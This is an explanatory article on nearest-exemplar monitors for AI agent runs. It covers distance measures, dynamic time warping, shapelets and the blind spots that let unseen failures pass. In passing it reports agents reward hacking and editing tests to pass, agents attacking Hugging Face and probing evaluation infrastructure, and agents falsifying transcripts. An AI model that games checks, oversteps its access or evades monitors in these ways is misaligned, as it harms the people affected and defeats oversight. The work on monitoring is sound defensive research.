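# Can nearest-exemplar monitors catch agent failures they have never seen?

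## What is a nearest-exemplar monitor, and what counts as a failure it has never seen?

A nearest-exemplar monitor is a program that checks an AI agent's work by comparing it with stored examples of earlier work that went wrong. If the new work closely resembles one of these failures, the monitor raises an alarm. This is a nearest-neighbour method, meaning that it judges a new case by the most similar old one. The method is appealing because nobody has to write down what a failure is, and keeping examples is enough. But an agent may fail in a way that resembles none of the examples. It is hard to say how much this matters, because the answer depends a good deal on what people mean by a failure the monitor has never seen.

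### Agents, runs and monitors

An agent, here, is a language model that acts as well as answers. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) describes the loop: the model looks at the state of its environment, reasons about it and acts, and each action alters what it will see at the following step. A coding agent might read a bug report, open a file, change a line, run the tests and read the result, and then go round again many times. The ordered record of all this is a trajectory, or run. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, the word means "the full sequence of the model's reasoning and actions". *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) writes the same thing as

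$$\tau = (Q, a_1, s_1, a_2, \dots, s_{T-1}, a_T)$$

where $Q$ is the task, each $a$ is an action and each $s$ is the state that follows it. The order carries information. An agent that backs up a database and then wipes it has done something quite different from one that wipes it first.

A monitor uses this record, finished or still growing, to detect whether something has gone wrong. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), it might find a mistake, an attempt at something unauthorised, or a strategy that nobody sanctioned. An alarm can trigger an automatic safeguard or call in a human reviewer. The argument for monitoring is that an agent with access to more systems can do more harm when it acts wrongly.

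AISI has reason to care about monitoring because agents have misbehaved in its own evaluations. Every model in its study of cheating on cybersecurity evaluations sometimes tried to cheat. When a configuration error made a task impossible, one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in a cyber evaluation had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists real-time monitoring among the changes it made before resuming them.

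The usual monitor today is an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the agent's run and judges whether something went wrong. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls it typical for one frontier agent to watch another. The judge works alongside ordinary security and network monitoring, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). It reviews the agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), or both. According to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), AI companies, third-party organisations and governments already use such monitors. Some developers combine several monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes probes on the model's internal activations, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent,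 an automated investigation and finally a human response.

According to the primer, many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. For the cheating study, AISI revised its judge several times to reduce false positives, then ran it on cases of cheating that people had identified by hand to estimate how many it missed. This is a sensible check, but it only measures performance on cheating that somebody has already recognised. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. A nearest-exemplar monitor has the same problem to a greater degree, because it consists entirely of recognised cases.

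### Two rules that treat the unfamiliar in opposite ways

Each stored failure is an exemplar, and the whole set of them, $F$, is the failure library. Let $d(x, f)$ be a distance between a new run $x$ and an exemplar $f$, computed from the actions or the text of the two runs, and small when they are alike. The nearest-exemplar rule is then:

$$\text{flag } x \text{ if } \min_{f \in F} d(x, f) \le r$$

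In words, find the stored failure closest to the new run and raise the alarm if it lies within the threshold $r$.

This example uses a library of three failures, invented distances between 0 and 1, and a threshold of 0.3. In the first failure, a coding agent could not make its program pass a test, so it edited the test. In the second, an agent sent the same failing search query forty times and ran out of steps. In the third, an agent tidying a project deleted a folder outside it.

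Now a coding agent working on a different program changes the expected value in a test so that its broken code passes. This run's distance is 0.2 from the edited test, 0.8 from the endless search and 0.7 from the deleted folder. The smallest distance is 0.2, so the monitor flags the run. Another agent, which handles refunds, emails a customer's file to the wrong company. Its distances, in the same order, are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The smallest is 0.6, so the monitor does not flag the run. Raising $r$ to 0.6 would catch the email, but the monitor would also flag every good run within 0.6 of any of the three failures, and there could be a great many of those.

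The monitor flags anything that falls inside a ball of radius $r$ around any exemplar. Each new exemplar adds a ball, so at a fixed threshold $r$, enlarging the library can add alarms, both true and false, but never remove them. The monitor passes everything outside the balls, whether it is harmless or a failure unlike any exemplar.

The opposite design stores good runs. A distance-from-success monitor holds a set $G$ of successful trajectories and applies the reverse test, usually with a different value of $r$:

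$$\text{flag } x \text{ if } \min_{g \in G} d(x, g) > r$$

This monitor needs no examples of failure. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* applies the same idea to a related task, finding which steps contributed to a failure after a run has failed. Its method learns the pattern of successful runs only, then marks the steps in the failed run that depart from it.

Suppose the threshold for this second monitor is 0.4. The nearest good run to the misdirected email is an ordinary refund at distance 0.5, so the monitor flags the email. The run with the doctored test is only 0.25 from a good run in which an agent fixed a similar bug honestly, because nearly every step is the same and only one edit makes the run a failure. The second monitor therefore misses the doctored test, which the first monitor catches, but it flags the email that the first monitor misses.

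Suppose an agent finishes its task correctly, but with a tool that no earlier agent had used, and its run ends up 0.7 away from every stored run, good or bad. A monitor that compares runs with stored failures counts an unfamiliar run as good by default, so it correctly raises no alarm. A monitor that compares runs with stored successes counts the same run as bad by default and raises a false alarm. Measuring distance from successes may still be the natural choice for catching failures nobody has seen before, but the number of false alarms depends on how often honest agents do unfamiliar things, which is probably often in open-ended work.

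### Four degrees of "never seen"

At least four different situations go by the name of a failure the monitor has never seen.

In the mildest sense, an unseen failure is a new instance of a known kind of failure. For example, the library may contain a run in which an agent edited a test, and another agent later edits a different test in much the same way.

An unseen variant is a new form of a kind of failure that the library already contains. For example, the library might contain a case where an agent cheated on a test by editing the test file. In an unseen variant, the agent passes the same test by writing code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer.

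An unseen kind of failure has no exemplar in the library. The misdirected customer file was one, because no exemplar in that library involved sending information to the wrong place.

A failure can also be new because it comes from a new agent or occurs in a new domain. For example, a bookkeeping agent that cannot make two accounts agree might alter the sheet that checks them. This kind of failure is old, but the tools, vocabulary and length of the run have changed, for good runs as well as bad ones. This novelty can be combined with any of the other kinds. AISI found that the cheating it caught varied widely between models, so switching models may change which failures occur as well as how they appear in the transcript.

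Whether the nearest-exemplar rule can catch a "never seen" failure depends on what is new about it. The rule is best suited to new instances of failures it already has exemplars for. Whether it catches a variant depends on whether $d$ responds to what the steps achieve or only to their surface features. It flags a failure of an unseen kind only if that failure happens to fall within $r$ of an exemplar of another kind. A new agent may shift all the distances, so that a threshold that worked before flags everything or nothing.

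Published results do not always make clear whether they concern new kinds of failure or known kinds in new settings. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) describes a monitor for robots that matches unfolding observations to known failure modes, and reports that it generalises better than trained classifiers on "OOD" (out-of-distribution) samples, meaning data unlike the training data. That label covers both a familiar kind of crash in a new building and a new kind of crash. OpenAI's alignment blog mentions "unknown unknowns" that arise only once models are exposed to the full range of real-world use, and this phrase could also cover both cases.

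Whether a failure is of a new kind also depends on whose list of kinds is used. *Sentry* (2026), which describes a system that steps in when an agent goes astray, sorts failures into three classes: actions that the environment cannot execute, failures of progress such as loops and stalls, and failures of reasoning or grounding. *AgentHER* (2026) has six: incomplete, constraint violation, wrong result, tool error, hallucination and off topic. The endless search is a progress failure in *Sentry* and probably "incomplete" in *AgentHER*. The doctored test is a constraint violation in *AgentHER*, if the rules forbade it, but it fits no obvious class in *Sentry*, since the action was executable, the agent made progress and its reasoning may have been coherent. Neither list has a class for "other", and *AgentHER* assigns every failed run one of its six types, so a new kind of failure would be given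 the closest type even if the fit was poor.

How finely a list divides failures into kinds affects how test results are interpreted. When a monitor catches a new failure, the catch counts as detecting an unseen kind if the list is fine. If the list is coarse, almost any new failure is a variant of a known kind, and catching it is little more than the monitor is expected to do.

An incident from July 2026 falls partly on each side of the line between seen and unseen failures. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluator METR, found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn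 how the automated scorer of their cybersecurity benchmark worked, rather than to steal answer keys.

Few failure libraries would have held an exemplar of that attack. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, titled her essay on it *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Yet Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) calls the attack "an unusually stark example of reward hacking", a familiar failure in which an agent pursues the score instead of the task. If so, the attack was an unseen variant of a known failure, and a library of ordinary cheating might have held something similar. A finer classification would treat hundreds of agents organising a joint break-in as a separate kind of failure. A monitor that compares one run at a time would also have had only each agent's part of the attack to compare.

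A failure can be unfamiliar and still detectable by other means. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's claim that its present system for monitoring chains of thought would have caught the early activity if it had been running in July, and would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is OpenAI's retrospective estimate of its own system, but if it is right, a nearest-exemplar monitor has to show an advantage over a judge that needed no matching example. Both monitors depend on accurate transcripts, and Henry cautions that the agents had worked on falsifying theirs. METR found small-scale spoofing in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

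### Counting hits and false alarms

Tests of monitors often use four measures, three of which are calculated directly from a table of counts. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 runs and 100 of them are bad.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad runs | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Good runs | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of good runs that it flags, 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are bad, 60 out of 105, or about 57%. Precision drops as failures become rarer, even if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same.

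Overall recall can hide poor recall on unseen kinds of failure. Suppose 80 of the 100 bad runs belong to kinds in the library and 20 to unseen kinds, and all 60 hits come from the 80. Recall is still 60% overall, but it is zero on unseen kinds. Large gaps in recall between kinds of failure also occur in practice. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) compared an LLM judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025) with its own monitor on the same real runs. The judge caught every case of goal drift, where the agent wanders from its task, but only 18% of the cases of context corruption, where the information the agent works from goes bad. The monitor caught every case of context corruption.

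The fourth measure, AUROC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random bad run scores as more suspicious than a random good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a nearest-exemplar monitor, a smaller distance to the library means more suspicion. Suppose two bad runs lie at distances 0.1 and 0.7, and two good runs at 0.5 and 0.9. The bad run is closer in three of the four possible pairs of a bad and a good run, so the AUROC is 0.75. But an operator who will accept no false alarms must set $r$ below 0.5, and can then catch only one of the two failures.

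The gap between the two figures can be far wider. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* also tested its monitors, unchanged, on new agents, using AFTraj-2K, a benchmark built by other people, which has 1,111 healthy runs and 771 failed ones. One monitor reached an AUROC of 0.745, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught only 4.8% of the failures, about as many as flagging one run in twenty at random would catch.

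## How is the distance between two agent runs measured?

The earlier examples used invented distances. To compute a real one, a designer has to decide how to represent each step of a run, whether to average the steps or keep them in order, and which formula to apply to the result. Each decision discards some information about how the runs differ, which later ones cannot recover.

This example uses three short runs by a coding agent, where R stands for reading a file, E for editing one, T for running the tests and D for deleting a test.

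- $H$ = R E T is a healthy run. The agent reads the code, fixes it and tests the fix.
- $L$ = R E T T T T T is a retry loop. The agent runs the same tests five times and changes nothing in between.
- $N$ = R E D T is a harmful run. The agent deletes a test that its edit did not pass, then runs the others.

### What a step becomes

One way to represent a run is the one used above, where each step becomes a symbol for the kind of action. A run is then a string, and methods for comparing words or DNA can measure the distance between two runs. But someone has to choose which actions get their own symbols. Many coding agents delete text with the same tool they use to edit it. If the symbol is the name of the tool, D becomes E and $N$ becomes R E E T, which looks like an ordinary run with two edits, and no distance computed from that string can recover the deletion.

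A program can instead count the steps of each type in a run. In the order R, E, T, D, the counts are (1, 1, 1, 0) for $H$, (1, 1, 5, 0) for $L$ and (1, 1, 1, 1) for $N$. It can also count the words in each step. Counts over a whole run lose the order of the steps, so a backup before a wipe gives the same counts as a backup after it.

Most recent work on agents uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model produces so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each action of a coding agent with its result and turns the pair into 768 numbers. The paper uses these to pick a representative set of benchmark tasks to rerun, not to detect failures. A simple classifier trained on the raw text to predict whether a run had passed relied on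 words like "passed" and on the names of particular code repositories. Two runs could therefore be close because they came from the same project, which would be a problem for any monitor too. After the researchers removed or masked these terms, the classifier was about as accurate (78.3% before and 80.3% after, on runs from several agent frameworks), but it now relied on words such as "scope" that reflect the task. So even cleaned text probably records what the agent was asked to do at least as strongly as how it behaved.

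The distance also depends on which parts of each run are embedded. *Divergent Paths* (2026), which predicts whether an unfinished run will fail, embeds the actions and the environment's responses but omits the agent's reasoning, because the reasoning added no signal in its experiments. A monitor built this way would miss a failure that shows only in what the agent says it intends.

The last option is to use a language model's activations as it processes the step. *ReCast* (2026) compared two kinds of activation from a 27-billion-parameter model with text embeddings from a much smaller one. The text embeddings separated the steps of failed runs best in most comparisons, though the advantage varied by dataset and measure. This result is convenient for an outside monitor, which often has only the transcript.

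Once steps are vectors, the comparison of two steps needs a distance of its own. The usual choices are Euclidean (straight-line) distance and cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between the vectors:

$$d_{\cos}(x, y) = 1 - \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) compares the paths of a language model's internal states. It notes that no distance is canonical in the space of these states, and uses several.

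### Averaging the steps

Runs differ in length, and the easiest way round this is to average. Mean pooling replaces the $T$ step vectors of a run with a single vector:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t$$

Comparing two runs then takes one operation, however long they are. But averaging discards the order of the steps and most of the information about any single step. *Temporal Pooling Strategies for Training-Free Anomalous Sound Detection with Self-Supervised Audio Embeddings* (2026) describes the same effect in recordings, where averaging suppresses background noise but can also smooth out a short anomalous sound.

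To measure the effect, we can give each symbol a vector with a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere. The average of $H$ is then (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0) and the average of $N$ is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), so the Euclidean distance between them is 0.29, while $L$ is 0.47 from $H$. In a run of 200 steps, replacing one edit with a deleted test moves the average by 0.007. Replacing ten file reads with ten test runs, as an honest agent might, moves it ten times as far.

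In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) blames this dilution for the failure of standard anomaly detectors on averaged embeddings of agent runs. The best of three detectors reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.69. The test had 1,000 good runs and 836 that a language model had corrupted, so flagging every run would have scored about 0.63. Dilution may not be the main reason for this poor result. In one of Advani's examples, two of the six steps are bad, and an average over six steps should still show that. Advani's next method also ignored the order of the steps, but it compared each run with the task the agent had been given, and F1 rose to about 0.82. The first detectors may therefore have done poorly because they had no information about the task.

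Some ways of pooling preserve more. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each position instead of the average. $H$ and $L$ both become (1, 1, 1, 0) and $N$ becomes (1, 1, 1, 1), so the loop can't be detected, but the deleted test counts in full even if it is one step in 200. *CLAD* (2026), a detector for compressed computer logs, uses max pooling for single spikes and mean pooling for changes spread thinly over many entries, alongside two other summaries. Ayyad and colleagues add the standard deviation to the mean, and attach the vectors of the first, middle and last steps to restore some of the order. Their rule picks the deletion as the middle step of $N$, but in a long run the middle step is unlikely to be the deletion.

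*Divergent Paths* also averages the steps of a run, but first passes them through a neural network that mixes information from each step into the others, so the average can still reflect their order. For each task, it then averages the known successes into one point and the known failures into another, and classifies a new run by its Euclidean distance to the two points. This is fast, and reasonable if the failures on a task resemble each other. But if one agent edited a test and another deleted a folder, the point halfway between those failures may not resemble any failure. A nearest-exemplar monitor avoids this by keeping each failure separate.

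### Edit distance and dynamic time warping

The alternative to averaging is to keep the steps in order and compare the two sequences. Matching steps by position does not work well, because if one agent reads an extra file at the start, all its later steps are misaligned. *Trust Your Instincts* (2026) reports a similar problem in robots, whose successful movements often differ in pace from the expert's demonstration, which makes a point-by-point comparison misleading. Elastic distances deal with this by stretching, skipping or inserting steps to line the sequences up.

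Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Let $a$ and $b$ be the sequences, and let $c(a_i, b_j)$ be 0 if the two steps match and 1 if they do not. Write $\mathrm{ED}(i, j)$ for the distance between the first $i$ steps of $a$ and the first $j$ steps of $b$. Then $\mathrm{ED}(i, 0) = i$, $\mathrm{ED}(0, j) = j$, and

$$\mathrm{ED}(i,j) = \min \begin{cases} \mathrm{ED}(i-1, j) + 1 \\ \mathrm{ED}(i, j-1) + 1 \\ \mathrm{ED}(i-1, j-1) + c(a_i, b_j) \end{cases}$$

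The first two lines skip a step in one sequence, which adds 1 to the distance. The third pairs a step from each sequence. A program fills in a table from small $i$ and $j$ upwards, and the last cell holds the distance between the full sequences.

Dynamic time warping (DTW) looks almost the same. Pathak, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems*, who use it to keep a robot in phase with a planned movement, start from $\mathrm{DTW}(0,0) = 0$, set the rest of the border to infinity, and apply

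$$\mathrm{DTW}(i,j) = c(a_i, b_j) + \min \begin{cases} \mathrm{DTW}(i-1, j) \\ \mathrm{DTW}(i, j-1) \\ \mathrm{DTW}(i-1, j-1) \end{cases}$$

DTW never skips a step. To advance in one sequence alone, it pairs the new step with the step where the other sequence is standing, and this costs nothing if the two match. The consequence shows up when the whole of $H$ is compared with longer and longer beginnings of $L$:

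| Beginning of $L$ | R | R E | R E T | R E T T | R E T T T | R E T T T T | R E T T T T T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit distance from $H$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| DTW from $H$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Edit distance grows by 1 with every pointless test. DTW pairs all five tests in $L$ with the single test in $H$, so the DTW distance between the healthy run and the loop is 0. More generally, two sequences have a DTW distance of 0 if collapsing consecutive repeats into one step makes them equal. *Semi-Metrification of the Dynamic Time Warping Distance* (2018) calls the collapsed sequence the condensed form. The agent that sent the same failing query forty times has the same condensed form as one that sent it once.

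The method is meant to treat a robot's slow reach and fast reach as the same movement. But a language-model agent's failure sometimes consists entirely of repeating itself, and the method may miss this for the same reason.

Part of this problem comes from the symbols used to represent steps rather than from DTW, so recording more detail in each step reduces it. Suppose each step includes its result, and a failed test is 0.3 away from a passed one. If the test in $H$ passes and all five in $L$ fail, the DTW distance becomes 1.5, and each further failed test adds another 0.3.

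The harmful run $N$ differs from the healthy run $H$ by one step, so the two are 1 apart under both distances. If $N$ is in a failure library, the threshold $r$ has to be below 1 to avoid flagging $H$. Edit distances are whole numbers, so edit distance then flags only exact copies of $N$. It misses an agent that reads two files before doing the same harm (R R E D T), because that run is also 1 away from $N$. Ignoring repeats helps here, since DTW puts that run at distance 0 and flags it.

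Both distances measure how much changed, not how bad the change is, and a grave failure can be a small change. A designer can give particular steps more weight, as in the weighted edit distance that *Edit Distance Approximation* (2026) studies, and count a deleted test as 10 instead of 1. That would put $N$ at a distance of 10 from $H$. But the designer would need to know beforehand that deleting tests is serious, and storing examples was meant to avoid that requirement.

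Most users of DTW limit how far it can stretch. A warping window $w$ allows step $i$ to pair with step $j$ only if $|i - j| \le w$. This prevents extreme alignments and, as Pathak and colleagues note, reduces the work from the order of $M \times N$ cells to $w \times \min(M, N)$, where $M$ and $N$ here are the lengths of the two runs. But a window does not solve the loop problem. DTW must pair the last step of $H$, its third, with the last step of $L$, its seventh, so the distance is infinite if $w$ is less than 4. At $w = 4$ it is still 0. *A Review and Evaluation of Elastic Distance Functions for Time Series Clustering* (Holder, Middlehurst and Bagnall, 2022) describes a gentler version, weighted DTW, which multiplies each mismatch by a penalty that grows with $|i - j|$. This distance is also 0, because the tests in $L$ match the test in $H$ perfectly and leave no mismatch to multiply.

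### Other elastic distances

*A New Lower Bounding Paradigm and Tighter Lower Bounds* (Chao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that DTW and six other elastic distances share one recurrence and differ mainly in how much they add to the total for a pairing and for a step taken in one sequence alone. Three of those six handle repeats and extra steps quite differently from DTW.

The longest common subsequence distance (LCSS) counts the steps that the two runs share in the same order, divides by the length of the shorter run and subtracts the result from 1. It has no separate penalty for steps between the shared ones. R, E and T occur in that order in both $L$ and $N$, so both are at distance 0 from $H$. *The Influence of Global Constraints on Similarity Measures for Time-Series Databases* (2011) mentions as a weakness that LCSS does not distinguish sequences that differ only in the size of their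 gaps. However, LCSS tolerates noise well, because an extreme value adds no more to the distance than any other mismatch.

Move-split-merge (MSM) allows repeats but adds a fixed penalty $c$ for each. It works on numbers, but if we apply it to symbols and count a mismatch as 1, the loop is at distance $4c$ from $H$ and the deleted test is at $1 + c$. Which failure looks worse therefore depends on $c$. The harmful run, with the deleted test, is farther from $H$ than the loop when $c$ is below ⅓ and closer when $c$ is above ⅓.

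Time warp edit distance (TWED) also increases with differences in timestamps, so two runs with identical steps can be far apart if one agent waited an hour between two steps.

| Distance from $H$ | to the loop $L$ | to the harmful run $N$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edit distance | 4 | 1 |
| DTW | 0 | 1 |
| LCSS | 0 | 0 |
| MSM with $c = 0.1$ | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Mean pooling, Euclidean | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Max pooling, Euclidean | 0 | 1 |

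The numbers are not comparable between rows, but a zero in any row means that the distance cannot tell the two runs apart. LCSS gives zero between $H$ and both bad runs, so a distance-from-success monitor that uses LCSS and has $H$ in its store passes both at any threshold, however many other good runs it holds. Each of these distances ignores some differences by design, for good reason in the field it came from. Whoever chooses one for a monitor therefore also chooses which failures can raise an alarm, usually before knowing what the failures will be. Running several distances side by side would cover more failures but raise more false alarms.

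### Searching a large library

Comparing two 200-step runs means filling in a table of 40,000 cells. Comparing a new run with 10,000 exemplars of the same length takes 400 million cells, and with embeddings, each cell requires comparing two long vectors. This is manageable for checking runs overnight but harder for checking thousands of agents as they work.

Chao and colleagues consider much faster exact methods unlikely because of the strong exponential time hypothesis, an assumption in complexity theory. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI posted proofs that the ordinary exponential time hypothesis is false, and a simpler refutation followed within a month, as Cook (2026) recounts in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. The strong version implies the ordinary one, so it is false too. This removes the argument against much faster exact methods but does not show that they exist. *Edit Distance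 Approximation* reports no known exact algorithm for edit distance that is substantially better than quadratic, although OpenAI announced an approximation algorithm in October 2026 that gets as close as desired to the true value in nearly linear time. For runs of a few hundred steps, the number of comparisons matters more than the time each one takes.

The standard way to make fewer comparisons relies on the triangle inequality, $d(x, z) \le d(x, y) + d(y, z)$, meaning that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. When it holds, a few known distances rule out whole regions of the library. *Time Warp Edit Distance with Stiffness Adjustment for Time Series Matching* proposes TWED partly because many search structures exist for distances that satisfy this inequality. Ordinary edit distance and MSM also satisfy it, but DTW does not.

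In a fourth run, $Z$ = R E D, the agent deletes the test and stops. The DTW distance between $Z$ and $L$ is 5, because each of the five tests in $L$ has to pair with something in $Z$ and nothing there matches. The distance from $L$ to $H$ is 0, so a search that used the triangle inequality would calculate that $Z$ is at least 5 from $H$ and skip the comparison. But the true distance between $Z$ and $H$ is 1. If $H$ were a stored failure, the monitor would miss an alarm it should have raised.

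How often dynamic time warping (DTW) distances violate the triangle inequality depends on the data. *Faster Retrieval with a Two-Pass Dynamic-Time-Warping Lower Bound* (2008) tested triples of artificial series and found no violations in two types of series, but for random walks, 20% of triples violated it under one version of DTW and 15% under another. Nobody seems to have published a rate for agent runs. *The Induced Matching Distance* (Perera-Lago, Torras-Casas and colleagues, 2025) groups robots by the DTW distance between their paths, using a method designed to work without the triangle inequality and when different paths have a distance of 0.

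DTW searches use lower bounds instead. The monitor matches each step of one run to the closest step in the other and adds up the distances. DTW has to pair every step with at least one step of the other run, so the true distance cannot be less than this sum. If the sum exceeds $r$, the monitor can skip the full calculation. Skipping it this way never changes which runs the monitor flags, whereas a search that wrongly assumes the triangle inequality can. For $Z$ and $L$, starting from the steps of $Z$ gives a bound of only 1, because R and E match and D does not, while starting from the steps of $L$ gives 5. Chao and colleagues observe that most existing bounds use only one side, and build one that uses both. On 128 datasets, it made nearest-neighbour searches between 24.6% and 84.9% faster than the previous best methods, across seven elastic distances.

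### Shapelets

All the distances so far compare whole runs, so they work poorly when the failure is one step long. Suppose the library holds the four-step run $N$, and an agent deletes a test at step 57 of a 200-step run. The edit distance between the two runs is at least 196, the difference in their lengths. The test deletion, which is the only step they share, hardly affects it.

A shapelet is a short piece of a sequence whose presence or absence distinguishes one class from another. Bagnall and Lines (2014), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Nearest Neighbour Time Series Classification*, recommend shapelet methods when the distinguishing shape is local and surrounded by noise. Many agent failures fit this description fairly well.

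The method starts from runs labelled good or bad and cuts out every piece of consecutive steps, usually within some range of lengths. Each piece is a candidate. To measure how far a candidate $S$ of length $\ell$ is from a run $x$, a program slides it along the run and keeps the best match:

$$d(S, x) = \min_{k} \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} c(s_j, x_{k+j-1})$$

Some candidates from the three runs give these distances:

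| Piece | $H$ | $L$ | $N$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E T | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| T T T | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The program then scores each candidate by how well its distances separate the good runs from the bad ones. It orders the runs from nearest to farthest, tries every cut-off, and usually measures the information gain, which is how much the cut reduces uncertainty about the label. With four good and four bad runs, the uncertainty starts at 1 bit. A candidate that puts all the bad runs on one side and all the good ones on the other gains the full bit. If one good run lands among the bad ones, the gain falls to about 0.55 bits. The few best candidates become the shapelets, and a new run gets its label from its distances to them.

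R can't distinguish these runs because every run contains it. D picks out the harmful run and T T T picks out the loop, which DTW on whole runs could not do. In a 200-step run, a perfect match at step 57 gives a distance of 0, whatever the other 199 steps are. Averaging over all the steps would let those 199 hide the deletion.

The idea also applies to embeddings, where a one-step shapelet is a vector and its best match is the nearest step in the run. *TripletAD* (2026) takes a related approach but learns a score instead of selecting pieces. It trains on agent runs with one error injected at a known step, then scores each step of a new run separately. Once the embeddings are computed, scoring takes 0.17 milliseconds per step on a single processor thread, or about 34 milliseconds for a run of 200 steps. Scoring steps separately can miss the retry loop, because each T in it is a normal step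 and the repetition shows only in a longer piece.

Finding shapelets requires good runs as well as bad ones, and a small library easily yields misleading shapelets. In the table, E T separates $N$ from the other two runs as cleanly as D does, because $N$ is the only run without a test straight after the edit. But an honest agent that reread the file before testing would also lack E T. A run of 200 steps contains 20,100 pieces, so a hundred such runs contain about two million candidates, and some will separate the labels by accident. The selection also works only on failures that somebody has already labelled. The refund agent that emailed a customer's file to the wrong company neither ran nor deleted tests, so no shapelet cut from $H$, $L$ and $N$ describes what it did.

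## Why are nearest-neighbour classifiers hard to beat on time series?

Much of the evidence for judging a sequence by its nearest stored example comes from time-series classification. A time series is an ordered list of numbers, such as a heartbeat trace, and a classifier assigns each new series to one of several known classes. One-nearest-neighbour DTW (1-NN DTW) finds the stored series with the smallest DTW distance to the new one and copies its label. A nearest-exemplar monitor does much the same, except that it stores only failures and applies a threshold. Researchers long regarded 1-NN DTW as very hard to beat, which was true until about 2015, but the best methods now make fewer than half as many errors.

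### The 2014 test

Most of the tests use the University of California, Riverside (UCR) archive, which grew from 47 datasets to 85 in 2015 and now has 128.

Bagnall and Lines compared nine classifiers at their default settings on 77 datasets, 43 of them from the archive. Two were nearest-neighbour classifiers, one using DTW and the other Euclidean distance, which compares series point by point. The other seven were standard methods that treat a series as an unordered set of measurements. Rotation Forest, a large group of decision trees that vote, had the best average rank. But its lead over 1-NN DTW was small enough to be due to chance, as was the difference between 1-NN DTW and a support vector machine, which here separated classes with a curved boundary. The study therefore found no evidence against the claim that 1-NN DTW is hard to beat, but it did not show that 1-NN DTW is best. Rotation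 Forest and the support vector machine did beat the Euclidean classifier, even without tuning.

Among the nine classifiers, 1-NN DTW had a better average rank on motion capture (3.0) than on image outlines (4.5). A program turns each outline into a series by tracing around the shape. Many of the outlines are rotated relative to each other, so their series start at different points, but DTW is designed only for small shifts in timing.

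### Why copying the nearest label works

One reason is that the training sets are often small. Of the 142 datasets in a later comparison, *Bake off redux* (Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall, 2023), 42 have fewer than 100 training series and another 32 have fewer than 300. That gives a method few examples from which to learn what matters in a series, whereas a nearest-neighbour classifier can compare a new series directly with each example. The best neural network in that comparison ranked sixth of eight methods on the smallest training sets and third on the largest.

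Nearest-neighbour classifiers also have almost nothing to tune, so they have few chances to fit noise. Bagnall and Lines let several neighbours vote and chose the number of neighbours on the training data, but this raised the average accuracy of unrestricted DTW by only 0.3 percentage points. Choosing the warping window on the training data raised accuracy by 1.8 points on average, but the median gain was 0.3 points.

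The method also suits classes in which every series is a noisy copy of the same overall curve, perhaps a little early or late. DTW removes much of the variation in timing and leaves the difference in shape. On five simulated datasets, 1-NN DTW had an average rank of 1.4, against 5.2 for Euclidean distance.

A class can also contain several shapes, and averaging its examples, as *Divergent Paths* does, would blur them together. On the UCR archive, *Uncertainty-DTW for Sequences and Visual Tokens* (2026) reports 71.2% accuracy for Euclidean nearest neighbours and 61.3% for a classifier that compares each series with the average of each class.

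These explanations are plausible, but none of the studies isolates how much each contributes, and the one about timing cannot apply to every dataset. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shuffled the time steps of every series in the same way. Accuracy barely changed on roughly a third of 112 datasets. The classes in those datasets differ in the values at fixed positions, so handling variation in timing does not explain why a classifier succeeds on them.

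Copying one label also has a drawback. *Robust and Efficient Noisy-Label Time-Series Classification via Dynamic Time Warping* (2026) points out that a mislabelled example passes its error on to any series nearest to it. In a failure library, one good run filed as a failure would raise false alarms on every good run that resembled it.

### The Cover and Hart bound

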